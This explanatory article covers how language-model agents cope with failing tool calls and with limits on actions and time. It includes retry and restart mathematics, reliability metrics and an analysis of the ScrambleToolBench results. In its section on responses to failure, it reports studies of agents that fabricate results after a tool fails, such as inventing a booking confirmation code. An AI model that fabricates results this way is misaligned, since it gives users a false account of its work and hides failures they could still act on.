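# How language-model agents cope with randomly failing actions and time limits

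## How language-model agents act, fail and run out of time

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result, until the task ends or something stops it. Many of these actions are tool calls, which ask outside software to do something such as read a file, query a database or book a flight. Like other networked software, these tools can fail because servers overload, permissions expire, or replies arrive late or with the wrong contents. The agent's next action then determines whether a temporary fault causes a brief delay or makes the whole task fail, and a limit on actions or time leaves it fewer options. Researchers study this behaviour mostly through fault injection, in which they deliberately make actions fail at a known rate or point and record what the agent does.

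### The agent loop in a flight booking

Suppose a traveller needs a flight to New York, but her manager has yet to approve the trip. Duffel, a company whose interface lets software search for and book flights, covers this case in *Holding Orders and Paying Later*. If nothing goes wrong, the agent makes six tool calls. It searches for flights, picks an offer that does not require instant payment, and creates an order of the type "hold". The reply contains an order number and a payment deadline. When the manager approves, the agent fetches the latest price, pays, fetches the order again to confirm that the airline has issued a ticket, and emails the itinerary.

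Each call follows the same cycle. The model writes a structured request with the name of a tool and its arguments. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next round. Many agents send these requests through the Model Context Protocol, a vendor-neutral standard for connecting models to tools.

In the simplest form of the loop, the environment doesn't change until the model finishes thinking. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a form in which the environment advances at a fixed rate and a default action runs whenever the agent hasn't produced one in time. An airline's hold behaves like the second form, since its clock keeps running while the model compares fares.

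The model also receives only the information that the surrounding software passes to it. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors* page distinguishes tool errors, which are returned to the model as ordinary results with an error flag, from protocol errors, which never reach the model. When an agent keeps repeating a call that cannot succeed, the model may not have received the reason it failed.

### Faults and failures

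*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) takes two terms from dependability engineering. A failure is any departure of a tool call from what the caller expects, and a fault is its cause. If a payment call returns an error, the error is the failure, and the fault might be an overloaded server or a revoked permission. The agent sees the failure and has to infer the fault, which is hard because different faults can produce the same failure. A payment call could time out because the server is busy, because it is down, or because the payment went through but the reply was lost.

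When an action fails, it helps the agent to find out first how long the failure will last. A transient failure clears by itself, as when a server is briefly busy and the next call works. A permanent failure recurs on every call until someone fixes the cause, for example by restoring a suspended account. An intermittent failure occurs in bursts, so one successful call after an error is weak evidence that the problem is over.

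Failures also differ in whether the agent can see them. An explicit failure returns an error message. A silent failure returns plausible but wrong or incomplete data, such as yesterday's fare or a list of flights that omits the cheapest. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls silent failures "implicit", and its benchmark, ToolMaze, includes transient and permanent versions of both kinds. Explicit failures carry messages such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and "Too Many Requests" if they are transient, and "Tool Not Found" and "Account Suspended" if they are permanent. Silent failures return corrupted data, with values that contradict one another, break a law of physics or have nothing to do with the request. The agent has to notice a silent failure before it can consider how long the failure will last.

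Correct data can mislead an agent in much the same way. Duffel's orders have a field that shows whether the order is awaiting payment. It changes to "false" both when the payment goes through and when the hold expires unpaid. An agent that checked only this field could email an itinerary for a seat that the airline had already released. Duffel's instructions add a second check, for the electronic ticket, which tells the two cases apart.

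Replies that arrive late or never arrive need separate handling. Iannillo and colleagues class these as timing failures, and replies that arrive but are wrong or unusable as content failures. A missing reply becomes an explicit failure only if the surrounding software stops waiting and reports a timeout. Otherwise the loop hangs, and the model never gets a turn to respond.

### Limits on actions and on time

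The simplest limit is a budget of actions for the whole task. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) sets one in a benchmark where agents must work out what commands with meaningless names do. Postponing a task and returning to it later does not reset the count. When the budget runs out, the task counts as failed and the agent moves on to the next. ToolMaze likewise stops a run after 25 steps. A booking agent that needs six calls and has a budget of ten has four left for mistakes or retries. The budget does not limit how long the agent can think.

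An execution window is a limit, also counted in actions, that starts with a trigger action partway through the task. In ScrambleToolBench, some tasks require the agent to finish a sequence and submit its answer within a set number of actions after a trigger command, and every reply shows how many remain. If the window expires, the environment resets and generates new intermediate values, so a code the agent found earlier no longer works. The agent loses its progress but can try again if its overall budget allows. A flight hold that lasted for five actions would work the same way. Duffel's real holds run on clock time, but when one expires, the airline likewise releases the seat and the agent has to create a new order.

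A deadline is a point in clock time after which an action no longer counts. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, study deadlines in simulated laboratory work, where a process continues while the model reasons and the next step is due at a fixed moment. If the model's answer is late or invalid, the system runs a fallback action, a preset safe choice such as rejecting the sample. Similarly, a travel office's system might alert a human clerk if its booking agent hasn't bought a ticket by five o'clock. Thinking and waiting use up the time before a deadline, but they don't use up a budget of actions.

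An action can meet its deadline and still fail because the agent chose it from an outdated observation. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, distinguishes actions based on stale observations from actions that arrive late. The booking agent runs the same risk when a fare changes after it last checked the price. If it tries to pay the old amount, Duffel's interface returns an error and the agent has to fetch the price again.

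Experiments mix these limits, and the details affect how widely their results apply. Iannillo and colleagues give each run 3,000 seconds and cap the number of rounds at 25 or 40, depending on the agent framework. A run that hits either limit stops and counts as a failure, with no fallback. In ScrambleToolBench, randomly injected timeouts count against neither the budget nor the window, so they don't directly penalize the agent. Outside a benchmark, however, a payment call that times out after thirty seconds uses up thirty seconds of the hold.

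### Responses to a failed action

Programmers had to classify errors by how to respond to them long before language models made calls. gRPC, a framework for calls between programs, gives a rule for this in *Status Codes*. A server should return "unavailable" if the caller can retry just the failing call, "aborted" if the caller should restart a longer sequence, and "failed precondition" if retrying is pointless until someone fixes the system's state. An agent faces the same choices, often with a vaguer error message, but has some options that ordinary client software lacks.

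Retrying (repeating the same action) suits transient failures. If the server is overloaded or has received too many requests, the agent should wait first, because an immediate retry adds to the load. Retrying is safest when the action is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once, as with fetching a price. Payments generally are not idempotent. Duffel's *Payments* page warns that after an internal server error the payment may exist on the airline's side, and tells the caller to contact support before trying again.

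Sometimes the tool works but the request is wrong, and the agent should correct the call. The Model Context Protocol's *1303 input validation errors as tool execution errors*, an accepted change to the standard, gives the example of a flight-booking tool that rejects a departure date in the past. The tool's published input format can require a correctly formatted date but not a future one, so the model learns of that rule only from the error message. If the message is sent as a protocol error, the model never sees it and may send the same date again. The change therefore sends such messages to the model as tool errors.

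Replanning means reaching the goal by another route. It suits permanent failures when such a route exists. If one flight-search tool has shut down, for example, the agent can use a different one. Backtracking means returning to an earlier step and redoing the work from there. It is appropriate when something the agent relied on is no longer true or never was. If the airline changes the flight between the hold and the payment, Duffel's interface rejects the payment. Retrying will not help, so the agent has to go back and create a new order. Silent failures often call for backtracking too, since the agent may discover a wrong fare several steps after adding it to the plan.

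The agent should stop and report the failure when no route remains, or none that fits in the time left. It should do the same when retrying is forbidden, as it is after Duffel's interface rejects a payment as likely fraud. In ToolMaze tasks with a single path and a permanent failure on it, Zhu and colleagues count a clean stop with a clear explanation as the correct outcome.

The remaining response to a failed call is to invent a result, which is never right. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) describes the agent's choice as either reporting the failure or asserting a value it does not have. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) similarly distinguishes honest failure from confident fabrication, in which the agent gives a specific wrong answer. For example, if an agent makes up a confirmation code after a payment fails, the traveller finds out only at the airport, instead of being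 able to call the airline when the payment failed.

A time limit can change the best response to the same error. An agent with an hour left on a booking hold can wait for an overloaded payment server to recover, but with one minute left it may do better to try a second payment method immediately, or to tell the traveller while she can still act.

### Measuring success and recovery

Single-run success is the share of runs in which the agent completes its task, and benchmarks differ in how strictly they check completion. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. It compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one correct final state, so an agent that books the right flight twice fails. It also checks that the agent's messages contain the information the user needed.

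An average over single runs can hide a good deal of inconsistency. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If the agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

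The metric pass^*k* is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. If an agent books the flight correctly in six of eight runs, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three runs contain only successes. Its pass^3 is therefore 20/56, or about 36%, although it succeeds 75% of the time.

The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Here pass@3 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any three must include a success. Pass@k suits work such as programming, where tests can identify a successful attempt and the rest can be discarded, but it suits bookings poorly because failed attempts may leave charges and stray reservations. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated sampling and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance.

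Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different scores on pass^k, the average chance that all k runs of a task succeed. An agent that always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a single-run success rate of 50% and a pass^8 of 50%. An agent with an even chance on every task has the same single-run success rate, but its pass^8 is about 0.4%. An engineer could deploy the first agent on the tasks it always completes, but there are no tasks the second agent always completes.

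Unlike those two measures, the recovery rate isolates what happens after a failure. It is the share of runs that get past an injected failure, out of all the runs that encounter one. For example, if 100 booking runs have a failure injected at the payment step, 20 might go wrong before reaching it. Of the other 80, 60 might get past the failure, and 50 of those might send a correct itinerary. The recovery rate would then be 60 out of 80, or 75%, while only 50% of all runs would succeed.

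Studies differ in what they count as getting past a failure. Zhu and colleagues count a justified decision to abandon an unsolvable task, while *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* reports honest failure separately from correct recovery. The same behaviour can therefore raise one study's published rate without changing another's.

### Failures of the environment and variation in the model

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same agent can act differently on identical input. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task under the same conditions. Lee calls these failures reliability failures, to distinguish them from capability failures, in which the model cannot do the task at all. In τ-bench, the same tool call on the same database always has the same effect. Runs differ only because the agent's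 model and a second model, which plays the customer, pick their words partly at random, so a low pass^k there is not evidence about broken tools.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency and robustness to faults separately. To measure consistency, they repeat each task under the same conditions, take the agent's success rate *p* on that task, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time on every task, and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails on each task, so an agent that fails every task still scores 1. To measure robustness, they divide the success rate with injected failures by the success rate without them, and cap the ratio at 1. If the booking agent completes 70 of 100 runs with working tools and 50 of 100 with the payment failure, its robustness score is 50/70, or about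 0.71.

The two sources are hard to separate in a single run because the model's choices determine which failures it meets. For example, an agent that chooses another airline may never call the broken tool. ToolMaze handles this by attaching the failure to a group of interchangeable tools, so that it affects whichever one the agent calls first, and by returning the same prepared response to every model. Iannillo and colleagues draw their failures from a seeded random sequence, which repeats exactly only if the agent makes the same calls in the same order. Because the agent may make different calls, they repeat each task with three seeds and pair every faulty run with one in which the injector passes all calls through unchanged.

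## What probability theory says about retries, restarts and time limits

If failures are independent and an agent always responds sensibly to them, simple arithmetic gives the share of runs it should complete. An agent that completes a much smaller share is either choosing badly or facing failures that are not independent.

### Success over many steps

Suppose that a task has *n* steps, that all of them must succeed, and that each fails with probability *p* regardless of what happened before. An agent that never retries then completes the task with probability

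$$(1-p)^n.$$

In one condition of ScrambleToolBench, Toh and colleagues make 15% of valid calls time out. At that rate, a 20-step task that needs every call to work succeeds about 4% of the time. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives an upper bound of $e^{-pn}$ on the probability of success, where *pn* is the expected number of failures, so this probability falls at least exponentially as tasks get longer. Wang, Wen and colleagues calculate in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) that even with a failure rate of 1% per step, the chance of an error-free run drops below half at 69 steps.

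If the agent may retry each step up to *r* times, a step fails only when all *r* + 1 attempts fail. The chance of completing the task becomes

$$\left(1-p^{\,r+1}\right)^n.$$

For the same 20 steps, allowing one retry per step raises the chance of success from 4% to 63%, and allowing two raises it to 93%. Allowing one retry per step adds at most three calls to the average run.

*AEROS* (2026), a paper on software for agents that control robots, includes a small check of the formula. With a 50% failure rate at one step, 49% of trials succeeded without retries and 79% succeeded with one retry. The formula predicts 75% with one retry, and the difference is within sampling error. But the experimenters injected the failures at random, so the result confirms the arithmetic without showing that real tools fail independently.

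Reserving a fixed number of retries for each step is wasteful. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) points out that a fixed total leaves fewer retries per step as the task gets longer, but that calculation divides the total evenly among the steps. An agent that can use four retries wherever failures occur has a 71% chance of completing a 20-step task, compared with 63% for an agent that has 20 retries but must reserve one for each step. The second agent does worse because a single step that fails twice ends the run, even if all the other retries are unused.

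Agents can also get past a fault by correcting the call or using another tool. If faults occur at a rate *f* per step, and the agent gets past any one of them with probability *q*, success is

$$\bigl(1-f(1-q)\bigr)^n.$$

If each step of a 20-step task has a 15% chance of a fault, an agent that recovers from half of its faults completes 21% of tasks, and one that recovers from 90% completes 74%. To complete 90% of tasks, an agent has to recover from about 96.5% of its faults.

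These formulas assume that the agent can tell failure from success. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) models a robot that relies on a checker with accuracy *α*, and that retries whenever the checker reports a failure. If an attempt succeeds with probability *s*, even unlimited retries complete a step correctly with a probability of only

$$\frac{s\alpha}{s\alpha+(1-s)(1-\alpha)}.$$

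If *s* is 85% and the checker is right 90% of the time, that limit is 98.1% per step, or 68% over 20 steps. The limit matters most for silent failures. False alarms also make the agent repeat actions that had worked, which is harmful if they are not idempotent, and the formula omits this harm.

### Finishing inside an execution window

Suppose that the agent must finish *m* steps within *k* actions, and that each failed attempt uses up an action. It succeeds if no more than *k* − *m* of its *k* attempts fail. The probability of this is a binomial tail:

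$$W=\sum_{j=0}^{k-m}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

The slack, *k* − *m*, is the number of actions that can fail while still leaving the agent enough to finish within the window. With eight steps (*m* = 8), a ten-action window (*k* = 10) and a 15% failure rate, the probability of finishing in time, *W*, is about 82%. If each expiry resets the work and the agent can start again, it needs 1/*W* windows on average, or about 1.2.

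The 82% is not a forecast for ScrambleToolBench, whose ten-action window leaves out injected timeouts.

A small change in slack has a large effect, as these figures for the eight-step sequence show:

| Actions in the window | Slack | Chance of finishing in one window | Average windows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 27% | 3.7 |
| 9 | 1 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 11 | 3 | 93% | 1.1 |
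| 12 | 4 | 98% | 1.0 |

If an agent with ten actions uses one on an unnecessary check, its chance of finishing the task drops from 82% to 60%. Backtracking can do more damage. If a failure forces the agent to redo two earlier steps as well as the failed one, it uses up at least three extra actions, and the agent has only two to spare.

Longer sequences need more spare actions. With two spare actions, a 16-step sequence finishes in one window only 48% of the time. Doubling the spare actions to four, in line with the doubled number of steps, brings this back up to 83%.

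The same calculation works for a deadline if the engineer knows how long successes and failures take. Suppose a successful call takes five seconds, a timeout takes thirty, and the agent has two minutes for eight steps. The successful calls need 40 seconds, and the remaining 80 leave room for two timeouts but not three. The chance of finishing is again 82% if the model's thinking takes no time. Thinking uses up the same 80 seconds, and if it takes more than 20 in total, two timeouts no longer fit.

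### When to stop retrying

The calculations so far treat every failure as transient. In practice the tool may be permanently down, and each failed retry makes that more likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. If the agent starts with a belief *π* that the tool is down, and a working tool fails at random with probability *p*, then after *j* failures in a row the belief should be

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi+(1-\pi)p^{\,j}}.$$

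If the prior chance that an action can never succeed (*π*) is 10%, and a working action fails 15% of the time (*p*), one failure raises the probability that the action can never succeed to 43%, two raise it to 83% and three to 97%. The chance that the next retry works falls from 49% after one failure to 14% after two and under 3% after three. One retry is reasonable here, but a third would almost certainly fail.

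The answer depends heavily on how common permanent failures are. Engineers have collected figures for computer hardware. Hou and Shin (1996), in *Determination of an Optimal Retry Time in Multiple-Module Computing Systems*, put the share of errors due to permanent faults below 10%, and perhaps as low as 2%. Pizza, Strigini and colleagues (1998), in *Optimal Discrimination between Transient and Permanent Faults*, cite published ratios of transient to permanent faults ranging from 4 to 1,000.

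Such a ratio can be treated as the odds, at the first error, that the tool is working rather than down. If a working tool fails 15% of retries, the agent should conclude that the tool is probably down after two failures in a row when the ratio is 4, and after five when it is 1,000. Old hardware figures are a poor guide to web services, so setting a sensible retry limit requires failure records from the tools the agent uses.

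Pizza and colleagues keep the diagnosis separate from the decision, because the best response also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. For an agent in an execution window, that harm depends on how many actions remain. Suppose a flight-search tool has failed once, and one successful search would finish the task. A second search tool has the same 10% chance of being down and the same 15% random failure rate, but the agent must first use one action to read how to call it.

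With one action left, the agent can only retry the old tool, which succeeds 49% of the time. With two left, it should switch at once, which succeeds about 77% of the time, compared with 56% for two more tries of the old tool. With three left, it can retry once and then switch, for an 88% chance of success. Switching first gives the same 88%, but retrying first makes the switch unnecessary about half the time. Even with four left, it should retry only once before switching, which gives 94%. A second retry lowers that to 90%.

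Progress also matters if giving up on a tool means losing the work done with it. In *Optimal Design and Use of Retry in Fault-Tolerant Computer Systems* (1988), Lee and Shin analysed a computer that can either keep retrying on a faulty module or restart the task on a working one. They minimized the expected completion time, with no deadline.

For an intermittent fault that has returned, Lee and Shin proved that the computer should either never retry or retry until the fault clears, provided that the fault doesn't become harder to clear the longer it lasts. Retrying is right when little work remains, because starting again would mean redoing nearly the whole task. For a new fault that might be permanent, retrying forever is never optimal. When the typical length of a fault is unknown, they found that under certain conditions the computer should raise its estimate of that length as the fault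 persists, and shorten the time it waits.

### Restarting from the beginning

A restart discards the current attempt and begins again. If steps fail independently at a constant rate and the agent keeps its finished steps, restarting only loses progress. Restarting helps when some attempts go so badly that they take far longer than a fresh one would.

*Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) gives the criterion. If *T* is the total time an attempt takes, restarting after a time *τ* can help if

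$$E[T-\tau \mid T>\tau] > E[T],$$

that is, if an unfinished attempt needs more additional time, on average, than a new one needs in total. That paper applies the rule to training small neural networks. Restarting after 418 passes through the training data cut the expected training time by about 40%.

An agent that sometimes gets stuck in a loop fits this pattern. Suppose that 70% of its runs take 10 actions and the rest take 100, for an average of 37. A run that hasn't finished after 10 actions needs 90 more, so the agent should restart. Restarting every 10 actions reduces the average to about 14 and, under a budget of 30 actions, raises the success rate from 70% to 97%.

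When the distribution of running times is known, restarting at one fixed interval minimizes the expected time to finish. The paper on neural networks attributes this result to Luby and colleagues (1993). *First Passage Under Restart* (2016) likewise finds that a fixed restart time beats random ones. But the wrong interval can keep an agent from ever finishing, as restarting after nine actions does in the example above.

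*Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts* (2017) warns that a badly chosen restart interval can be much worse than no restarts. It describes a safer schedule, also due to Luby and colleagues, which slowly lengthens the intervals and needs no knowledge of the distribution. Its expected running time exceeds the optimum by only a logarithmic factor. *Choosing restart strategy at partial knowledge of process statistics* (2023) gives rules that guarantee an improvement when only summary figures, such as the median completion time, are known.

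### Expected Recovery Regret

Success rates ignore how much an agent spends on recovery. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, propose a measure that includes the cost. Each step of a run incurs a loss of 1 if it ends in an unresolved tool failure, plus a smaller penalty for the tokens (units of text) that the model reads and writes. Later steps count for less, by a factor *γ* = 0.9 per step. If *L* is the total loss, the Expected Recovery Regret of a way of recovering *π* is its expected excess over the best possible way *π*\*:

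$$\text{ERR}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[L(\pi)-L(\pi^*)\right].$$

Nobody knows the best possible way, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu estimate the regret from an efficiency score:

$$\text{ES}=\frac{R}{1+\lambda C}.$$

Here *R* is the share of runs that succeed, *C* is the token cost as a share of the highest cost observed, and *λ* = 0.5 sets the weight of cost. They call *R* the recovery rate, although it counts success over the whole run. The law they claim is

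$$\text{ERR}\approx\frac{1-\text{ES}}{1-\gamma}=10\,(1-\text{ES}).$$

The derivation assumes that costs have an upper limit, that losses grow smoothly with the size of a disturbance, that the pattern of failures doesn't change over time, and that costs vary little between runs.

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu tested the law on four benchmarks, with four openly available models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and 200 runs per combination. They compared four recovery methods with an agent that had none. That agent had an efficiency score of 0.312, from which the law predicts a regret of 6.88, and the measured regret was 7.17. The best method, Fortify, had a score of 0.814, with a predicted regret of 1.86 and a measured regret of 1.87. When they subtracted cost from success instead of dividing success by cost, the methods kept the same order, but the predictions were off by 14% to 17%. In a separate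 test, they increased the variation in cost while holding its average fixed. Rare, very high-cost recoveries then accounted for most of the measured regret, which the law badly underestimated.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu say they measured regret against the best method they tested, because the true optimum is unknown. By that definition the best method should have zero regret, but the lowest of the five values is Fortify's 1.87. They concede that the shared reference point may explain part of the agreement, and that they did not estimate the law's scaling constant independently.

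The formula also overstates regret when some tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks are impossible, even an ideal agent has an efficiency score of at most 0.8. The formula then gives it a regret of at least 2, although its regret is zero by definition. An engineer can use the efficiency score to rank recovery methods on the same tasks, but the predicted regret does not measure the distance from the best achievable result.

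### When failures are not independent

Real failures tend to share causes. *GraphFlow* (2026), which describes automated workflows for clinics, gives the examples of an outage at a shared supplier and a clinic that lacks an authorization. The model can also be a shared cause, since a single incident in a large model-serving system can disrupt thousands of customer requests (*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, 2025).

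*Grounded Scaling* notes that when a shared cause clusters failures in bad sessions, a chain of steps without retries can succeed more often than the independent formula predicts, because the good sessions have fewer failures. With retries, the chain can succeed less often than the formula predicts, because retrying cannot rescue a session in which the tool is down throughout. The table shows these effects for the 20-step task. The average failure rate is 15% in every column, but the share of failures that come from session-long outages differs.

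| Retries per step | All failures independent | Half from session-long outages | All from session-long outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 17% | 85% |
| 1 | 63% | 81% | 85% |
| 2 | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 92.5% | 85% |

The independent formula underestimates how often agents that never retry will succeed and overestimates how often agents that retry persistently will. An engineer who relied on it would keep adding retries after they had stopped helping, instead of adding the second supplier the task needed.

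Short bursts of failures weaken retries in the same way. Suppose the first attempt at each step fails 15% of the time, but each immediate retry fails 60% of the time because the server is still overloaded. One retry per step then gives 15% success over 20 steps instead of 63%, and two give 33% instead of 93%. The formula with *f* and *q* still holds if the engineer measures *q* rather than calculating it from the failure rate. Many agents retrying at once can also prolong the overload.

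Slack also helps less when failures come in bursts. If the average failure rate stays at 15% but each failure has a 60% chance of being followed by another, the agent with eight steps and ten actions finishes in one window 76% of the time, down from 82%. With only eight actions, and so no slack, its chance rises from 27% to 51%.

The Bayesian calculation is affected most. Pizza and colleagues assume that a transient fault has usually ended before the next test. If it hasn't, a second failure is weak evidence of a permanent fault. If a transient failure has a 60% chance of repeating, three failures in a row raise the probability of a permanent fault to 67%, not 97%. Waiting before a retry makes the next result more informative because it gives a transient fault time to clear.

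Dependence can also arise inside the agent. A failed attempt usually stays in the model's input, where it may mislead the next one. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this with two success rates: *p*₀ for the first attempt at a whole task and a lower *p*₁ for every later attempt. The chance of success within *K* attempts is

$$p_0+(1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right].$$

Yang applies this to published results from Verdent, a coding agent, on a benchmark of real software issues. Verdent solved 76.1% of the issues on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's formula matches the 81.2% if *p*₁ is about 11%. Yang recommends clearing the failed attempt from the model's input before retrying.

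The match does not test the theory, because Yang chose *p*₁ to produce it. Some issues may be too hard for the agent however often it tries, and Yang's other data support that explanation. Another coding agent, USEagent, started afresh on each attempt, so earlier failures could not mislead it, but it still solved only 49.5% of issues within five attempts. If the attempts were independent, the expected figure would be 86.7%. Yang attributes this gap to differences in difficulty between issues, which could also account for Verdent's results. Restarts likewise help an agent that was unlucky, but not one that cannot do the task.

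Wang and colleagues collect further evidence from several experiments that errors make later errors more likely. The coding agent SWE-agent, running on GPT-4, eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Hard tasks could also explain that difference. An experiment in which researchers inserted wrong answers into a model's history provides stronger evidence, because the model's later accuracy fell.

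Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how this affects long tasks. At each step, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs have not failed if the agent never removes its errors, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance per step of finding and removing an error.

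## An experiment with random failures and limits on the number of actions

ScrambleToolBench, which Toh and colleagues released in August 2026, tests random failures and limits on the number of actions in the same environment. It also hides the tools' functions from the agent. This lowers the scores more than the failures and limits do, so the results are easy to misread.

### The simulated terminal

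The agent works at a simulated computer terminal with 28 tools for system administration tasks such as reading files, decoding text and looking up network addresses. The tools have their ordinary names in a control condition, but in every other condition each tool has a meaningless name such as "fn_fc40", and the labels in its output are meaningless too.

The agent has to find out what each tool does by calling it. Nine tools take no arguments, so one call is enough. For the other 19, the first call returns an error that shows the argument format, and the second shows what the tool does. Trying every tool therefore takes at least 47 calls.

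The tasks come from 20 templates. In one, the agent must find an encrypted file, decode it and decrypt it. Each task needs four tools and a final submission, so an agent that knew the right tool names could finish in five actions. The budget is 100 actions per task. The agent can also skip a task or end the whole episode.

Each episode has five tasks in a row. The history of earlier tasks stays in the model's input, so what the agent learns in one task can help in the next. In the scrambled baseline, which has meaningless names but no other difficulty, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 42 actions on the first task and fewer than 6 on the fifth. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 50 to 7.

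Toh and colleagues count an episode as complete only if the agent solves all five tasks. Under this strict measure, an agent with an independent 90% chance of solving each task would complete only about 59% of episodes.

### Three stressors

The first stressor is that 15% of valid calls time out at random. These timeouts use up neither the budget nor an execution window, so the agent's only risk in retrying is another timeout.

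The second stressor is an execution window of ten actions after a trigger command. When the window expires, the agent loses its intermediate results but keeps what it has learned about the tools.

The third stressor is renaming, which Toh and colleagues call mapping drift. Between one task and the next, seven of the 28 tools exchange names. This has a 71% chance of affecting at least one of the four tools that the next task needs. The agent receives no warning, and the old names still work but now run different tools.

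Renaming can act like a silent failure. In one episode, the agent running on Qwen 3.6 27B had been searching files with "fn_fc40". After a renaming, the same command returned an empty list, as if nothing had matched. The agent guessed that the file name had a numeric ending or some other pattern, and kept calling the wrong tool with slightly different arguments.

Toh and colleagues applied each stressor separately to the scrambled tools, and then all three together. They did not test the stressors in pairs or apply any of them to tools with ordinary names.

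### Completion rates

Averaged over the 15 models, the completion rate fell from 93% with ordinary names to 3% with scrambled names and all three stressors. Scrambling the names alone reduced the average to 32%, which accounts for 61 of the 90 percentage points lost. Six models completed no episodes in the scrambled baseline, so the stressors could not lower their scores further.

The kind of meaningless name may also affect the baseline. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) had Claude Opus play a game of opening locked doors within a limited number of actions. Opus won 26 of 40 episodes when the labels were single letters, and won less often when they were random strings or invented words. ScrambleToolBench uses short strings of letters and digits, so some of its difficulty may come from keeping track of the names.

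*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark in which agents learn poorly documented tools by using them, describes poor documentation as a pervasive problem in deployed systems. But even a poorly documented tool usually has a name that hints at its purpose. The stressors' effect has to be measured against the 32% baseline, and the result applies to agents that are still learning their tools.

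Models varied widely around the 32% average. Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash completed every episode in the scrambled baseline and together account for 20 of the 32 points. The effect of the stressors is clearest in these three models, because scrambling alone did not make them fail.

Random timeouts hardly changed their completion rates. Execution windows reduced the rate from 100% to 70% for Sonnet 5, to 80% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and to 65% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Renaming affected the first two less. Sonnet 5 still completed every episode, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 90%. With all three stressors, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 25% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 20%, and Sonnet 5 and the other 12 models completed none.

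The table shows how many models completed at least one episode in each condition, and how many actions the three strongest models used per completed episode.

| Condition | Models completing any episode (of 15) | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 15 | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Scrambled baseline | 9 | 116 | 81 | 95 |
| Baseline with timeouts | 8 | 114 | 98 | 94 |
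| Baseline with windows | 7 | 140 | 91 | 114 |
| Baseline with renaming | 5 | 194 | 152 | 163 |
| Baseline with all three | 2 | none completed | 179 | 216 |

Renaming adds far more actions than windows do, but these models fail fewer episodes with it. Sonnet 5 used 78 extra actions per episode after renaming and still finished every time. With windows, its completed episodes took only 24 extra actions, but it failed 30% of the time. The averages leave out failed episodes, which probably took longer. Even so, the comparison suggests that a strong model can still succeed after a long search if it can search at any point in a 100-action budget. The same model does much worse when the work has to fit into ten consecutive actions.

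A task takes only five actions, so an agent that already knew what each tool did would have little trouble with a ten-action window. The limit makes the task harder because the agent is still working out which tool does what. The 65% to 80% completion rates therefore don't predict how well these models would meet the same limit with familiar tools.

### The combined effect

Together, the stressors lower completion rates much more than their separate effects would suggest. For Sonnet 5, only windows noticeably lowered the completion rate on their own, so the combined rate would have been about 70% if the effects were independent, but it was 0%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, multiplying the separate rates gives about 72%, but the observed rate was 20%.

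Renaming and windows probably make each other harder to handle. In the renaming condition, Sonnet 5 averaged 37 actions on each task after the first, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 29. A search that long doesn't fit into a ten-action window, so the agent has to either find the moved tools before it runs the trigger command or spread the search over several windows and lose its intermediate results each time.

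This explanation doesn't require timeouts, and the experiment cannot show how much they contributed. To measure how random failures interact with a window, Toh and colleagues would have needed a condition that combined the two but kept names stable. Even that condition would understate the problem in practice, where a failed call usually uses up one of the window's few spare actions.

### Uncertainty in the scores

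Each completion rate rests on 20 episodes, so one episode changes it by five percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 43% to 82% for Gemini 3.5 Flash's 65% with windows, and from zero to 16% for Sonnet 5's zero with all three stressors. The ranking of the three models within a condition therefore means little.

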